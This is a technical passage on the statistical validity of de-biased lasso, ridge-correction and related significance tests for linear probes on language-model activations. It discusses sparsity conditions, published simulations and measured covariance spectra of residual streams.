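The condition describes a limit and its constants are unspecified, so these figures are only orders of magnitude. If every constant were 1, the bound on the remainder would be 0.48k standard errors for 300 examples. A bias of that size would raise the Type I error of a nominal 5% test to about 8% for k = 1 and 16% for k = 2. The actual bias may be much smaller, because the bound assumes that all the individual errors add in the same direction. Javanmard and Montanari's finite-sample theorem is not much help here because it requires, among other things, at least 1,600κ⁴ log d examples, where κ measures how heavy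 the tails of the activations are. Even for independent Gaussian coordinates, that is about 5,400 examples.

### A weaker sparsity condition

The lasso itself estimates β accurately under the much weaker condition k ≪ n / log d. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Debiasing the Lasso*, asked whether the de-biased estimator could come close to that. They removed one column of X at a time and studied how the lasso solution changes when it is put back. For Gaussian activations with known Σ, this shows that the individual errors largely cancel, and the normal approximation holds if

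k ≪ n / (log d)².

For d = 4,096, the right-hand side is about 4 for 300 examples and 14 for 1,000.

This result needs an additional assumption about Σ. For any set of coordinates up to a certain multiple of k in size (at least 33k), the absolute values in each row of the inverse of their covariance matrix must add up to less than a fixed constant. This holds, for instance, if the coordinates correlate only within small separate groups, or if the correlation between coordinates i and j is r to the power |i − j|, with r fixed between 0 and 1. Without this assumption, the proof gives only the older condition. A researcher can avoid the assumption by fitting the lasso on half of the examples and computing the correction on the other half, but then the result depends on the random split and the correction uses only half the labels.

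If Σ is unknown and M comes from nodewise regression, the rows of Ω must be sparse too. Let s be the largest number of off-diagonal non-zeros in any row. The theorem also requires s to be well below n / log d, and the smaller of k and s to be well below √n / log d. For 300 examples, n / log d is about 36. So the weaker condition on β helps only if Ω is very sparse. If each coordinate depends on many others, the limit on k is again about 2.

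A better proof can't remove this limit entirely. Cai and colleagues review results on the shortest possible confidence intervals for one coefficient when Σ is unknown and Ω may be dense. For k up to about n / log d, an interval that is valid for every β with k non-zeros must have a worst-case length of order 1/√n + k log d / n. With 300 examples and k = 20, the second term is almost ten times the first. When k exceeds √n / log d, no method can adapt its interval length to the unknown k and remain valid. With a known Σ, the length is of order 1/√n throughout this range.

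### The interval and the p-value

If the remainder is negligible, the standard error of b̃ⱼ is

SE = σ̂ √(mᵀΣ̂m / n),

where σ̂ is an estimate of the noise level. The 95% confidence interval is b̃ⱼ ± 1.96 SE. The p-value for the coefficient null βⱼ = 0 is

p = 2[1 − Φ(|b̃ⱼ| / SE)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Suppose the lasso sets coefficient 1,207 to zero, the correction is 0.15, σ̂ is 1 and mᵀΣ̂m is 1.2. The standard error is then 0.063, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.27, and the p-value is 0.018. A coefficient can therefore be significant even if the lasso sets it to zero.

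The t test had no estimate of σ because least squares fitted the labels perfectly. The lasso penalty prevents a perfect fit, so its residuals contain information about the noise. Javanmard and Montanari use the scaled lasso, which estimates β and σ together, and show that it estimates σ consistently when β is sparse enough.

The guarantees also depend on several assumptions about the activations:

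- The examples are independent, and the activations have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning roughly that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution.
- The eigenvalues of Σ lie between two positive constants that don't change as d grows. No direction has almost no variance, and none has a variance that increases with d.
- For nodewise regression, the rows of Ω are sparse.

The eigenvalue assumption matters for the lasso as well as for M. Adding a vector v to β doesn't change the fit if Xv = 0, but the lasso can still find a sparse β if no such v has most of its weight on a few coordinates. The compatibility condition is a precise version of this requirement, and Javanmard and Montanari show that it holds with high probability under the first two assumptions if n is a large enough multiple of k log(d/k).

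The test has less power when the other coordinates predict coordinate j well. In large samples, mᵀΣ̂m is at most about Ωⱼⱼ, which is one over the variance in coordinate j that the others don't explain. With 300 examples, 80% power at the 5% level requires βⱼ to be about 0.16σ if coordinate j is uncorrelated with the rest. If the others explain 90% of its variance, Ωⱼⱼ is 10 and βⱼ has to be about 0.51σ. For Gaussian activations, Javanmard and Montanari prove that no valid test could do much better, even one that used knowledge of which other coefficients are non-zero. The possible improvement depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

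### Error rates in simulations

In their first set of simulations, Javanmard and Montanari drew Gaussian activations in which each coordinate had a correlation of 0.1 with the five coordinates on each side and none with the rest. Between 10 and 50 coefficients were non-zero, all sharing one value (0.1, 0.25 or 0.5), and the noise variance was 1. For each of 12 configurations, they kept the activations and β fixed and drew new noise 20 times.

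In *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression*, Smith (2026) repeated six of the 12 configurations with the software's default settings and added nodewise regression to the comparison. In *Hypothesis Testing in High-Dimensional Regression under the Gaussian Random Design Model*, Javanmard and Montanari (2014) ran simulations with more coordinates than examples. They used both uncorrelated coordinates and the correlation pattern above, with 10 draws per configuration. The table shows the range of results across configurations for tests at the 5% level.

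| Source | n | d | k | Method | Type I error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanmard and Montanari | 1,000 or 2,000 | 600 or 1,500 | 10–50 | Optimised M | 3.8–5.5% | 96.6–98.1% |
| Smith | 1,000 | 600 | 10 or 30 | Optimised M | 3.6–5.5% | 95.8–97.1% |
| Smith | 1,000 | 600 | 10 or 30 | Nodewise M | 4.2–5.1% | – |
| Javanmard and Montanari | 600 | 1,000 | 25–100 | Nodewise M | 1.0–2.6% | – |

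In every configuration, the Type I error is close to or below 5% even though k exceeds √n / log d, by a factor of up to 28. So the sparsity condition can be far too strict when the coordinates are almost uncorrelated.

These results give only limited support for using the method on probes. In the first three rows, n is larger than d, so an ordinary t test would also have been valid. (One figure caption in the original paper mentions 1,000 parameters, so that paper may have swapped the labels for n and d, but Smith's simulations clearly use 600 coordinates.) The Type I errors are also averages over hundreds of coordinates. Because β and the activations stay fixed, the remainder could push the error rate far above 5% for a few coordinates without changing the average much. None of the designs has strong correlations, and Smith recommends that future simulations use designs that weaken or violate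 the compatibility condition. When β is dense, the remainder can produce many false positives.

Nodewise regression had more power than the optimised M in Smith's simulations when the coefficients were small. With 30 coefficients of 0.1, nodewise regression detected 82% of them and the optimised M detected 70%. In the simulations with d above n, nodewise regression detected only 20–32% of coefficients of that size. Javanmard and Montanari's own test in that paper detected 45–56%, with a Type I error of 4.8–6.7%. Their test uses Σ, or an estimate that assumes Σ is sparse, and multiplies the correction by 1/(1 − k̂/n), where k̂ is the number of non-zero lasso coefficients. In their simulations, this factor was needed to produce a normal distribution when there were three examples per non-zero coefficient, but made little difference when there were 30.

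Both groups of researchers also analysed a genetic dataset closer in size to a probing study, with 4,088 gene-expression levels and 71 samples of bacteria that produce riboflavin. Here √n / log d is only about 1. After correcting for the number of genes, Javanmard and Montanari found two significant genes, YXLD and YXLE. Smith used the same method with default settings and found genes including ARGF and LYSC, neither of which Javanmard and Montanari had found. Nobody knows the true coefficients, so we can't tell which result is right, but the conclusions evidently depend on the settings. Smith takes the method's narrow confidence intervals on these data as evidence that it is precise, but the intervals could equally be too narrow, since their width doesn't include the remainder.

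### A test based on ridge regression

Bühlmann's 2013 paper *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* corrects ridge regression instead of the lasso. As the ridge penalty approaches zero, the expected value of the ridge estimate, given the activations, approaches Pβ, where P is the projection onto the space that the 300 activation vectors span. Coordinate j of this is

Pⱼⱼβⱼ + Σₗ≠ⱼ Pⱼₗβₗ.

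The sum over the other coordinates is the bias that made the simple ridge test invalid. Bühlmann's test estimates this sum by substituting the lasso coefficients for the true ones, subtracts the estimate, and divides by Pⱼⱼ. The remaining error is at most the largest ratio |Pⱼₗ/Pⱼⱼ| times the total absolute error of the lasso, again a product of two small quantities. The test increases the p-value to allow for a bound on this error, whereas the de-biased lasso treats its remainder as zero.

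This makes the test conservative. In the simulations with 1,000 coordinates and 600 examples, its Type I error was 0.9–2.4% and its power was 14–26%. In Smith's replication, its Type I error was 3.5–4.5%. The original simulations also include four error-rate entries between 22% and 35% for this method, but these are probably misprints, because the accompanying text describes its error rate as below 5%. Javanmard and Montanari found no significant genes with it on the riboflavin data.

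### Testing many coordinates or a direction

A researcher who tests all 4,096 coordinates at the 5% level should expect about 200 false positives even if every p-value is valid. The Bonferroni correction rejects only when a p-value is below 0.05/4,096, or about 0.000012. Javanmard and Montanari prove that the correction keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5% in the limit, under the same assumptions as before. An estimate must then be 4.4 standard errors from zero, and the coefficient needed for 80% power rises from 0.16σ to 0.30σ. Cai and colleagues also review methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false.

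Small biases inflate the false-positive rate more at strict thresholds. A remaining bias of half a standard error raises the false-positive rate of a 5% test by about a half, to 8%. At the Bonferroni threshold, the same bias multiplies the rate for that coordinate by 4.5.

For a small group of coordinates chosen in advance, the de-biased estimates are jointly normal, with covariance σ²MΣ̂Mᵀ/n restricted to the group. A chi-squared test can therefore check whether all the coefficients in the group are zero.

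The Bonferroni procedure also tests the global null, β = 0, and rejects it if any coordinate is significant. The sparsity assumption always holds under this null, so it does not limit the test's validity. If λ is large enough, the lasso then returns exactly zero and there is no remainder. Sparsity still affects power, since the test can only detect a β with at least one large coefficient.

Testing the weight along a direction v takes more care, because rotating the axes to make v the first coordinate would usually turn a sparse β into a dense one. Cai and colleagues describe a method that keeps the original axes and corrects vᵀb̂ directly, replacing eⱼ with v in the optimisation problem. This alone fails if v is dense. A unit vector spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates has entries of 1/64, or 0.016, which is far below the allowed error μ. The solution is then m = 0, which makes no correction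 and has an estimated variance of zero. A further constraint prevents this by keeping vᵀΣ̂m close to ‖v‖².

### De-biased logistic regression

For yes/no labels, the logistic version starts from a lasso-penalised logistic regression. Let h(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), so that h(xᵀb̂) is the predicted probability of a "yes". Leaving out the intercept, the corrected estimate is

b̃ⱼ = b̂ⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(mᵀxᵢ)(yᵢ − h(xᵢᵀb̂)),

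with a weight wᵢ for each example. Here β stands for the coefficients of the logistic model, which must be correct and sparse. The error now has three parts. Two correspond to the normal term and the remainder in linear regression. The third arises because h is curved, so the difference between the true and predicted probabilities is only approximately linear in β − b̂. An extra constraint on the entries of Xm keeps this part small.

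Cai and colleagues describe two choices of weights. Setting wᵢ to 1/h′(xᵢᵀb̂), where h′ is the slope of h, cancels the slope and allows the same m as in linear regression. But the weight is 4 for a predicted probability of 0.5 and about 101 for 0.99, so a few confident predictions can dominate. Setting every weight to 1 gives a smaller standard error, but the proof requires fitting b̂ on separate examples.

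Both versions require k ≪ √n / (log d · log n). For d = 4,096, the right-hand side is 0.4 with 300 examples and 0.6 with 1,000, and it reaches 1 only at about 5,000. The constants are again unspecified, but by this measure a typical probing dataset is too small to meet the condition with even one non-zero coefficient.

A researcher can also apply the linear method to labels coded as 0 and 1, which tests the β of the best linear predictor. The residual variance then generally differs between examples, so the usual standard error is wrong. Replacing σ̂²mᵀΣ̂m with the average of (mᵀxᵢ)²rᵢ², where rᵢ is the lasso residual for example i, corrects the estimated variance of the normal term. It does not reduce the remainder, so β still has to be sparse.

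## False positives when the signal is spread over many coordinates

The de-biased p-value is calculated as if the remainder, the part of the error that is not normal noise, were zero. *Significance testing in non-sparse high-dimensional linear models* (Zhu and Bradic, 2016) works out how badly this approximation can fail in a simple case where β is dense.

In their example, the coordinates of the activations are independent standard normal variables, and the label is y = xᵀβ + e, where the noise e has variance 1. The tested coefficient βⱼ is zero, and every other coefficient equals a/√d for a fixed a. With a = 1 and d = 4,096, each is about 0.016. Each has a negligible effect on the label, but together they contribute about a² to its variance.

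The lasso sets every coefficient to zero if no coordinate's sample covariance with the label exceeds the penalty λ. The true covariances are only a/√d, but sampling noise raises the largest sample covariance to about √(1 + a²) · √(2 log d / n). Zhu and Bradic's penalty, 16√(log d / n), is larger than this for any a up to 10, so the probability that the lasso sets every coefficient to zero approaches 1 as n grows.

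The de-biased estimate then consists entirely of the correction. Since the true precision matrix is the identity, the correction is just an average of products:

b̃ⱼ = (x₁ⱼy₁ + … + xₙⱼyₙ)/n.

Because βⱼ is zero, the label is independent of coordinate j. Each product has mean zero and variance 1 + a², so b̃ⱼ is approximately normal with standard deviation √(1 + a²)/√n. But the test uses a standard error of 1/√n, which counts only the noise. It rejects when |b̃ⱼ| exceeds z/√n, where z is the nominal critical value (1.96 for a 5% test). The Type I error is therefore

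2 − 2Φ(z/√(1 + a²)).

| a | Share of label variance that is linearly predictable | Type I error at nominal 5% | Type I error at nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 38% | 25% |
| 3 | 90% | 54% | 42% |
| 10 | 99% | 85% | 80% |

The test produces more false positives when the activations predict the label better. Zhu and Bradic highlight the 80% in the last row, which occurs only when the label is almost noiseless. The second row is less extreme. For a balanced yes/no label and Gaussian classes, a share of 50% means that the best possible linear probe has an AUC of 0.92. A test of the global null is unaffected, because a = 0 under that hypothesis.

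Neither n nor d appears in the formula. More labels help only once the lasso can detect the individual coefficients. Detecting coefficients of 0.016 would take more than 100,000 labels.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve the problem either. When a = 1, each test's error rate at the Bonferroni threshold for 4,096 coordinates is about 160 times its nominal level. If half of the coefficients are zero and the other half share the same total signal, the test would find about four false positives and six true ones. A valid procedure should have at most a 5% chance of any false positive.

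### Missing variance

The example uses a very large penalty and a known noise variance, which are both unusual choices. The penalty makes little difference, because if β points in a random direction, 300 examples contain no information about 93% of it on average. No estimate could then explain much more than 7% of the signal's variance.

The false positives in this example depend on using the known noise variance, which a researcher would normally estimate from the lasso residuals. Here the lasso predicts zero for every example, so the residuals are the labels themselves, and their variance is about 1 + a². With this estimate the standard error is correct, and the Type I error returns to 5% for every a. The excess false positives therefore come from a standard error that omits variance the researcher could have estimated from the data. However, the corrected test has little power, because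 its standard error is several times larger than any of the coefficients.

The repair takes more care when the lasso selects some coordinates. Celentano, Montanari and Wei (2020), in *The Lasso with general Gaussian designs with applications to hypothesis testing*, analysed this case for Gaussian activations in the proportional regime, where d and n grow together. They show that the unexplained signal raises the effective noise variance from σ² to

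τ² = σ² + (the lasso's prediction error).

The standard deviation of the residuals is smaller than τ because the lasso has fitted some of the noise. If the lasso selects k̂ coordinates, this standard deviation is about τ(1 − k̂/n), so dividing it by 1 − k̂/n gives an estimate of τ. With 300 examples and 60 selected coordinates, the uncorrected value is about 20% too small. For independent coordinates, this theory also covers dense β.

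The correction term in the de-biased estimate needs the same division. Without it, a coefficient that the lasso selects keeps a bias towards zero of about λk̂/(n − k̂). For λ = 0.24 and 60 selected coordinates, that is 0.06, or about one standard error when σ = 1. For a coordinate that the lasso leaves at zero, the factor cancels when the estimate is divided by its standard error. *De-Biasing The Lasso With Degrees-of-Freedom Adjustment* (2019) reports unadjusted estimates that were substantially too low, even with independent coordinates, for 4,000 examples, 6,000 dimensions and 20 to 120 non-zero coefficients.

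Celentano and colleagues extend their result to correlated coordinates, but their estimator then uses the true covariance matrix Σ. Their guarantee for the adjusted de-biased lasso also applies only to the average error rate over all coordinates, so a particular coordinate could still have a high error rate.

### Bias from correlated coordinates

When Σ is unknown, correlations can produce an error that no variance estimate removes. To see this, let u be the sum of the other 4,095 coordinates divided by √4,095, where those coordinates are again independent standard normals. Let the tested coordinate be

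xⱼ = (u + v)/√2,

where v is independent standard normal noise, and let the label be y = u + e, with e of variance 1. The true coefficient of xⱼ is zero, because the other coordinates determine u exactly and v has nothing to do with the label.

The nodewise regression could detect this from data only by predicting xⱼ from the other coordinates. But xⱼ's correlation with each of them is only 0.011, well below the sampling error of 0.058, so the nodewise lasso selects none. The lasso for the label also selects none of them. The de-biased estimate is then the slope from an ordinary regression of y on xⱼ alone, which is about 0.71. Its standard error is about 0.07, so the estimate is ten standard errors from the true value of zero, and the test rejects almost every time. With 1,200 labels, the estimate would be twenty standard errors from zero.

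This Σ is well conditioned, with all eigenvalues between 0.29 and 1.71, and every pairwise correlation is tiny. But the sparsity assumption fails for both β and row j of Ω.

In Zhu and Bradic's example, the remainder varied randomly around zero from sample to sample, so it acted as extra noise that a researcher could measure from the residuals. Here it has nearly the same value in every sample, and a researcher can't detect it from the residuals because the fit has attributed part of the signal to xⱼ. The estimate of 0.71 correctly measures how strongly the coordinate is associated with the label, so the test is in effect a test of association.

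The same thing can happen when Javanmard and Montanari's method cannot meet its constraint and falls back on the identity matrix. Battey and Reid (2022), in *On inference in high-dimensional regression*, report that the constraint often could not be met in the examples they tried. *Small Tuning Parameter Selection for the Debiased Lasso* (2022) proposes deliberately overfitting the nodewise regression to reduce the bias. Overfitting leaves less of the tested coordinate's variation unexplained, so the standard error tends to grow.

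This kind of bias can also occur when β is sparse. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, studied it mainly in post double lasso, a close relative of the de-biased lasso. That method runs one lasso to predict the label and another to predict the tested coordinate, then fits an ordinary regression on everything either lasso selected. In one simulation with 500 examples, the tested coordinate had a coefficient of zero, and five of the 200 other coordinates affected both it and the label.

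When the five effects were 0.15 each, in standardised units, both lassos almost always missed all five. The usual formula for omitted variables then gives a bias of 0.10, or 2.3 standard errors, so a nominal 5% test would give a false positive about 62% of the time. When the effects were 0.5, the method found all five and the bias disappeared. The risk of false positives is therefore greatest when coefficients are too small for the lasso to detect but large enough together to bias the estimate.

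With a larger sample, the coefficients that cause false positives are smaller, but the problem remains. With 10,000 examples, 4,000 coordinates and five effects of 0.05, the same calculation gives a bias of 1.2 standard errors and a Type I error of about 23%. Here k is 5 and √n / log d is 12, so even a researcher who knew k might have thought the sparsity condition was roughly satisfied. Wüthrich and Zhu also derive lower bounds showing that the de-biased lasso can have the same problem.

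They suggest increasing both penalties and checking whether the estimate changes. This can reveal a bias that depends on a few borderline coordinates, but it would be falsely reassuring in the example with u. Both lassos already omit all the relevant coordinates in that example, so larger penalties would leave the wrong estimate at 0.71.

### Simulations with a dense β

Zhu and Bradic simulated 200 examples with 500 coordinates each. Most non-zero coefficients were random numbers between 0 and 0.28, so the total signal grew with the number of non-zeros, k. They tested the hypothesis that one coefficient was 0.14, its true value, using the true noise variance and precision matrix. The table compares their results for normal errors with the values the formula above gives for the average size of their coefficients.

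| Non-zero coefficients (k) | Predictable share of label variance, independent coordinates | Type I error from the formula | Simulated, independent coordinates | Simulated, neighbours correlated at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| 20 | 34% | 11% | 11% | 6% |
| 50 | 57% | 20% | 13% | 16% |
| 100 | 73% | 30% | 27% | 19% |
| 200 | 84% | 43% | 36% | 34% |
| 500 | 93% | 60% | 57% | 42% |

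Each simulated figure comes from only 100 datasets, so it could easily be off by several percentage points. The formula still fits the independent case well, though it is somewhat too high in most rows, probably because the lasso finds part of the signal. The excess false positives in that column therefore come mostly from variance missing from the standard error, and a standard error based on the residuals would have largely corrected them. For the values of k in the table, CorrT, a test that Zhu and Bradic designed for dense models, had error rates of 2–5% with independent coordinates and 2–16% with correlated ones.

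A second set of simulations is closer to what a researcher would do, because the test had to estimate the precision matrix by nodewise regression. Zhu and Bradic's *Linear Hypothesis Testing in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2016) reports results over 500 simulated datasets, each with 100 examples and 500 coordinates. Neighbouring coordinates had a correlation of 0.4, and every coefficient was 0.13. At a nominal 5% level, the de-biased lasso rejected a true null about one coefficient 33.4% of the time, and post double lasso rejected it 27.2% of the time. The de-biased lasso rejected a true null about the sum of all 500 coefficients, which is a dense direction, 67.2% of the time. When only two coefficients were non-zero, its error rates for the two kinds of null were 8.2% and 7.4%.

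These results don't distinguish the effect of missing variance from that of bias. Estimating the noise may not fully solve the problem, since Zhu and Bradic warn that the scaled lasso's noise estimate can be too close to zero when β is dense.

Zhu and Bradic also analysed gene expression in 114 breast cancer patients, testing which of about 20,000 genes were related to the gene BRCA1 given all the others. The lasso set every coefficient to zero, as in their theoretical example. They list eight genes that the de-biased test found significant and CorrT did not, and suggest that these results may be false positives. That is plausible, but the eight test statistics were only between 2.0 and 2.5 in absolute value, so none would have survived a correction for 20,000 tests. An all-zero lasso fit is also ambiguous, because one would expect it whether the signal is dense or absent.

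### Simulations with a dense precision matrix

Battey and Reid tried the opposite combination, a sparse β with a dense Ω. All pairs of coordinates had the same correlation, either 0.1 or 0.9, which makes every entry of Ω non-zero. They used 35 or 70 examples, 1,225 or 2,450 coordinates, and five coefficients equal to 1.

The de-biased lasso did well on the coefficients that were zero. Its nominal 99% intervals had a median coverage of at least 99.9% in six of the eight configurations, and 96.6% and 98.1% in the other two. One reason is that the remainder is a product of two errors, so a sparse β can compensate for a poor estimate of Ω. Another is that the off-diagonal entries of this Ω are each tiny and matter mainly when many coefficients add up in the same direction.

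The medians don't show some failures, though. In the hardest configuration, with 35 examples, 2,450 coordinates and a correlation of 0.1, about 32% of the zero coefficients had coverage of 90% or less, so a nominal 1% test on them had a Type I error rate of at least 10%.

Battey and Reid ran another simulation with the riboflavin gene data and artificial labels that depended on five of the genes. The 95% intervals were too wide, with a median coverage of 99.8%. Their median length was 4.3, while the non-zero coefficients were 1, so a test based on these intervals would rarely have detected the effect of any of the five genes.

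Coverage was systematically worse for the non-zero coefficients in the equal-correlation simulations, and other studies with sparse β found the same pattern. In *Debiased Inference via Posterior Corrections for High-Dimensional Regression* (2025), the de-biased lasso did about as well as the paper's own method when the coordinates were independent. In one of the other settings, with 100 coordinates and five non-zero coefficients, the de-biased lasso's intervals covered a coefficient of 1 only 59% of the time.

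*De-biased Lasso for Generalized Linear Models with A Diverging Number of Covariates* (2021) reports simulations of logistic regression with 300 examples and 500 coordinates. The bias of the de-biased estimate grew almost in proportion to the true coefficient, and the correction worked less well as the number of non-zero coefficients rose from a few to about ten. A bias proportional to the coefficient is zero when the coefficient is zero, so it needn't cause false positives in a test of βⱼ = 0. But it makes the estimate and its confidence interval unreliable for judging the size of a weight.

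## Whether neural activations meet the assumptions

How much these failures matter for probes depends on β and Σ in real networks. The de-biased p-value requires a sparse β, eigenvalues of Σ that are neither very large nor very small, light tails and independent examples. It usually also requires sparse rows of Ω.

### Sparsity depends on the coordinate system

Assuming that β is sparse means assuming something about the coordinate axes as well as the label. Suppose a researcher multiplies every activation vector by the same rotation matrix Q. The coefficient vector becomes Qβ, and every prediction stays the same because (Qx)ᵀ(Qβ) = xᵀβ. But if β had a single non-zero entry, a random rotation turns it into a vector with 4,096 non-zero entries, each typically about 1/64 the size of the original. So k goes from 1 to 4,096 although the layer encodes the same information. The precision matrix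 becomes QΩQᵀ, so its rows can also change from sparse to dense. Ridge regression gives the same predictions before and after the rotation, but the lasso doesn't, because it penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which the rotation changes.

Most probes read the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. In a model like Llama, each layer reads the stream through some weight matrices and writes to it through others. If every writing matrix is multiplied by a rotation matrix Q and every reading matrix by Qᵀ, the whole stream rotates but the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Normalisation between layers doesn't interfere, because it divides the vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change, and its separate scaling of each coordinate can be moved into the next weight matrix beforehand. Since the network's function doesn't depend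 on the choice of axes, there is no reason to expect "true" and "false" to differ along only two or three of them.

Training may still favour some axes, since common optimisers such as Adam adjust each coordinate separately. A few residual coordinates do stand out, but that doesn't make β sparse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes "massive activations", extremely large values that occur in a few coordinates at a few token positions.

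Sparsity is more plausible for the neurons inside a layer's feed-forward block (its MLP). The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons before that step would change the output. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites earlier work that restricted a probe to one neuron at a time and found neurons that respond to a single concept. However, Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 such neurons per layer, so with 300 examples √n / log d is still only about 2.

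### What sparse probes reveal about β

Fitted probe weights are more concentrated in some models and layers than in others. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, on two Gemma-2 models. The weights on the residual stream clustered near zero with no large outliers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found very few sizeable weights in probes on the middle layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but weights that were more spread out in OLMo 7B and Phi 15B. Fitted weights are only indirect evidence about β, because a squared penalty spreads weight over correlated coordinates and the lasso concentrates it.

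Comparisons of predictive performance are more informative. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 80,000 sentences, half of them scrambled. A probe with a squared (ℓ2) penalty, trained on the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, reached an AUC of 0.76 on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, and about 0.81 on CoLA, a set of sentences with acceptability judgments.

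They then joined all the layers into one vector, which has about 131,000 coordinates for this model, and used the lasso (ℓ1) penalty to select as few as 0.01% of them. An ℓ2 probe refitted on those ten or so coordinates still worked well. Probes on random subsets of the same size also picked up some of the signal, but probes on the lasso-selected coordinates did better, especially when the subsets were small.

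A dense β can also produce this result, so the result doesn't establish that β has only about ten non-zero entries. Suppose every coordinate equals the label plus its own independent noise, with label and noise both of variance 1. The best predictor gives all 4,096 coordinates the same weight, so k is 4,096, yet any ten coordinates explain 91% of the label's variance. The success of random subsets suggests that grammaticality is at least partly like this, with many coordinates carrying the same signal.

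*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) has perhaps the strongest result in favour of sparse probes. It trained probes on 900 prompts to predict whether a model needed to call a tool, then tested them on 2,250 prompts. A sparse probe on neurons, with 151 non-zero inputs, reached a test AUC of 0.934. A dense ℓ2 probe on 94,720 residual-stream coordinates reached only 0.880, although it separated the training prompts almost perfectly (0.9998). The two probes differ in their inputs as well as their penalties, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference, and the paper warns against concluding that dense probes are generally weak.

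Even this result is far less sparse than the de-biased lasso requires. The number of inputs used should be small compared with √n / log d, which is 3.6 with 900 examples and only 4,096 coordinates, but the probe used 151. In interpretability, "sparse" usually means a small fraction of the coordinates, whereas the theory requires a small absolute number, close to one when there are a few hundred labels.

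Many sparse-probing studies also select coordinates by a method that reveals little about β. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses a common procedure on 113 classification tasks with up to about 1,024 training examples each. It ranks the coordinates by the difference between the two classes' mean activations, keeps the top few and fits a probe to those. This ranking measures each coordinate's own association with the label, so it would not select a coordinate like x₂ in the earlier example, which had a large coefficient because it cancelled noise.

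A signal can also be compact in a different basis. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used probes to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of a random process. Most of the information was in the first 64 to 128 principal components of a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. Ω is also exactly diagonal in the principal-component basis, so each of its rows has only one non-zero entry. But 64 non-zero coefficients are still too many for 300 labels, and most of the components cannot be located from 300 activation vectors.

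### Measured spectra of Σ

The eigenvalues of Σ are the variances of the activations along its principal components. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) measured them in six language models. The participation ratio in the table is (Σλ)² / Σλ², summed over all the eigenvalues λ. It is 1 if one direction has all the variance and d if all d directions have equal variance.

| Model and layer | Dimension (d) | Participation ratio | Components for 90% of variance |
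|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, final | 768 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Pythia-70m, final | 512 | 113 | 309 |
| Qwen3, final | 1,024 | 31 | 456 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, final | 3,584 | 19 | 723 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, middle | 3,584 | 1.02 | 1 |

No layer in the table has close to equal variances, and other measurements are consistent with this. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scaled each activation vector to length 1 and found that 30 components held 40–90% of the variance in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that what a single Llama layer adds to the residual stream lies mostly in 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

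The most extreme values come from massive activations. In the middle layers of ten models, Delisle and Tan found 70–99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 97%, but it fell to 3% when they left out the first token of each text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% without the first token. A probe that reads only the last token of each statement therefore mostly avoids the problem in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe that averages over all tokens may not, because a large constant at the first token contributes less to the average in longer texts, which makes text length a major source of variance.

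A large eigenvalue violates the upper bound in the theory, but small eigenvalues are a bigger problem for a test of one coefficient. Ω has eigenvalues 1/λ, so a small error in a small λ becomes a large error in Ω. An error of 0.02 either way puts 1/λ between 0.98 and 1.02 if λ is 1, but between 14 and 33 if λ is 0.05.

Small eigenvalues also widen the confidence intervals when Σ is known exactly. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that the eigenvalues in the OLMo and Pythia models roughly follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to 1/i^α. With α = 1.15 and 3,584 dimensions, the participation ratio is about 20, and about 720 components are needed to explain 90% of the variance. Both numbers are very close to Quemy's figures for the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

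The next table applies the power law to the running example, assuming that the coordinates have an average variance of 1 and that the principal components have no special relation to the coordinate axes.

| Exponent α | Largest eigenvalue ÷ smallest | Variance of a coordinate that the others don't explain | Coefficient needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equal) | 1 | 100% | 0.16σ |
| 1 | 4,096 | 22% | 0.34σ |
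| 1.15 | 14,000 | 12% | 0.48σ |
| 1.5 | 262,000 | 1.5% | 1.3σ |
| 2 | 17 million | 0.04% | 7.7σ |

With the power-law exponent that fits Qwen2.5-7B, a coefficient has to be about three times as large to be significant as it would with uncorrelated coordinates. This estimate may be too low, because Ω depends on the small eigenvalues, which could fall faster than the power law predicts. The participation ratio and the number of components needed for 90% of the variance depend instead on the large eigenvalues.

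The same calculation suggests that the rows of Ω are dense. For α = 1.15, the other 4,095 coordinates together explain 88% of the variance of coordinate 1,207, but their typical weight in that prediction is only about 0.01. A nodewise lasso with 300 examples can't estimate thousands of weights that small. The axes of real activations may be less arbitrary than the calculation assumes, particularly for MLP neurons, but the residual stream's symmetry under rotation makes a sparse Ω implausible there.

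### Low-variance directions and intrinsic dimension

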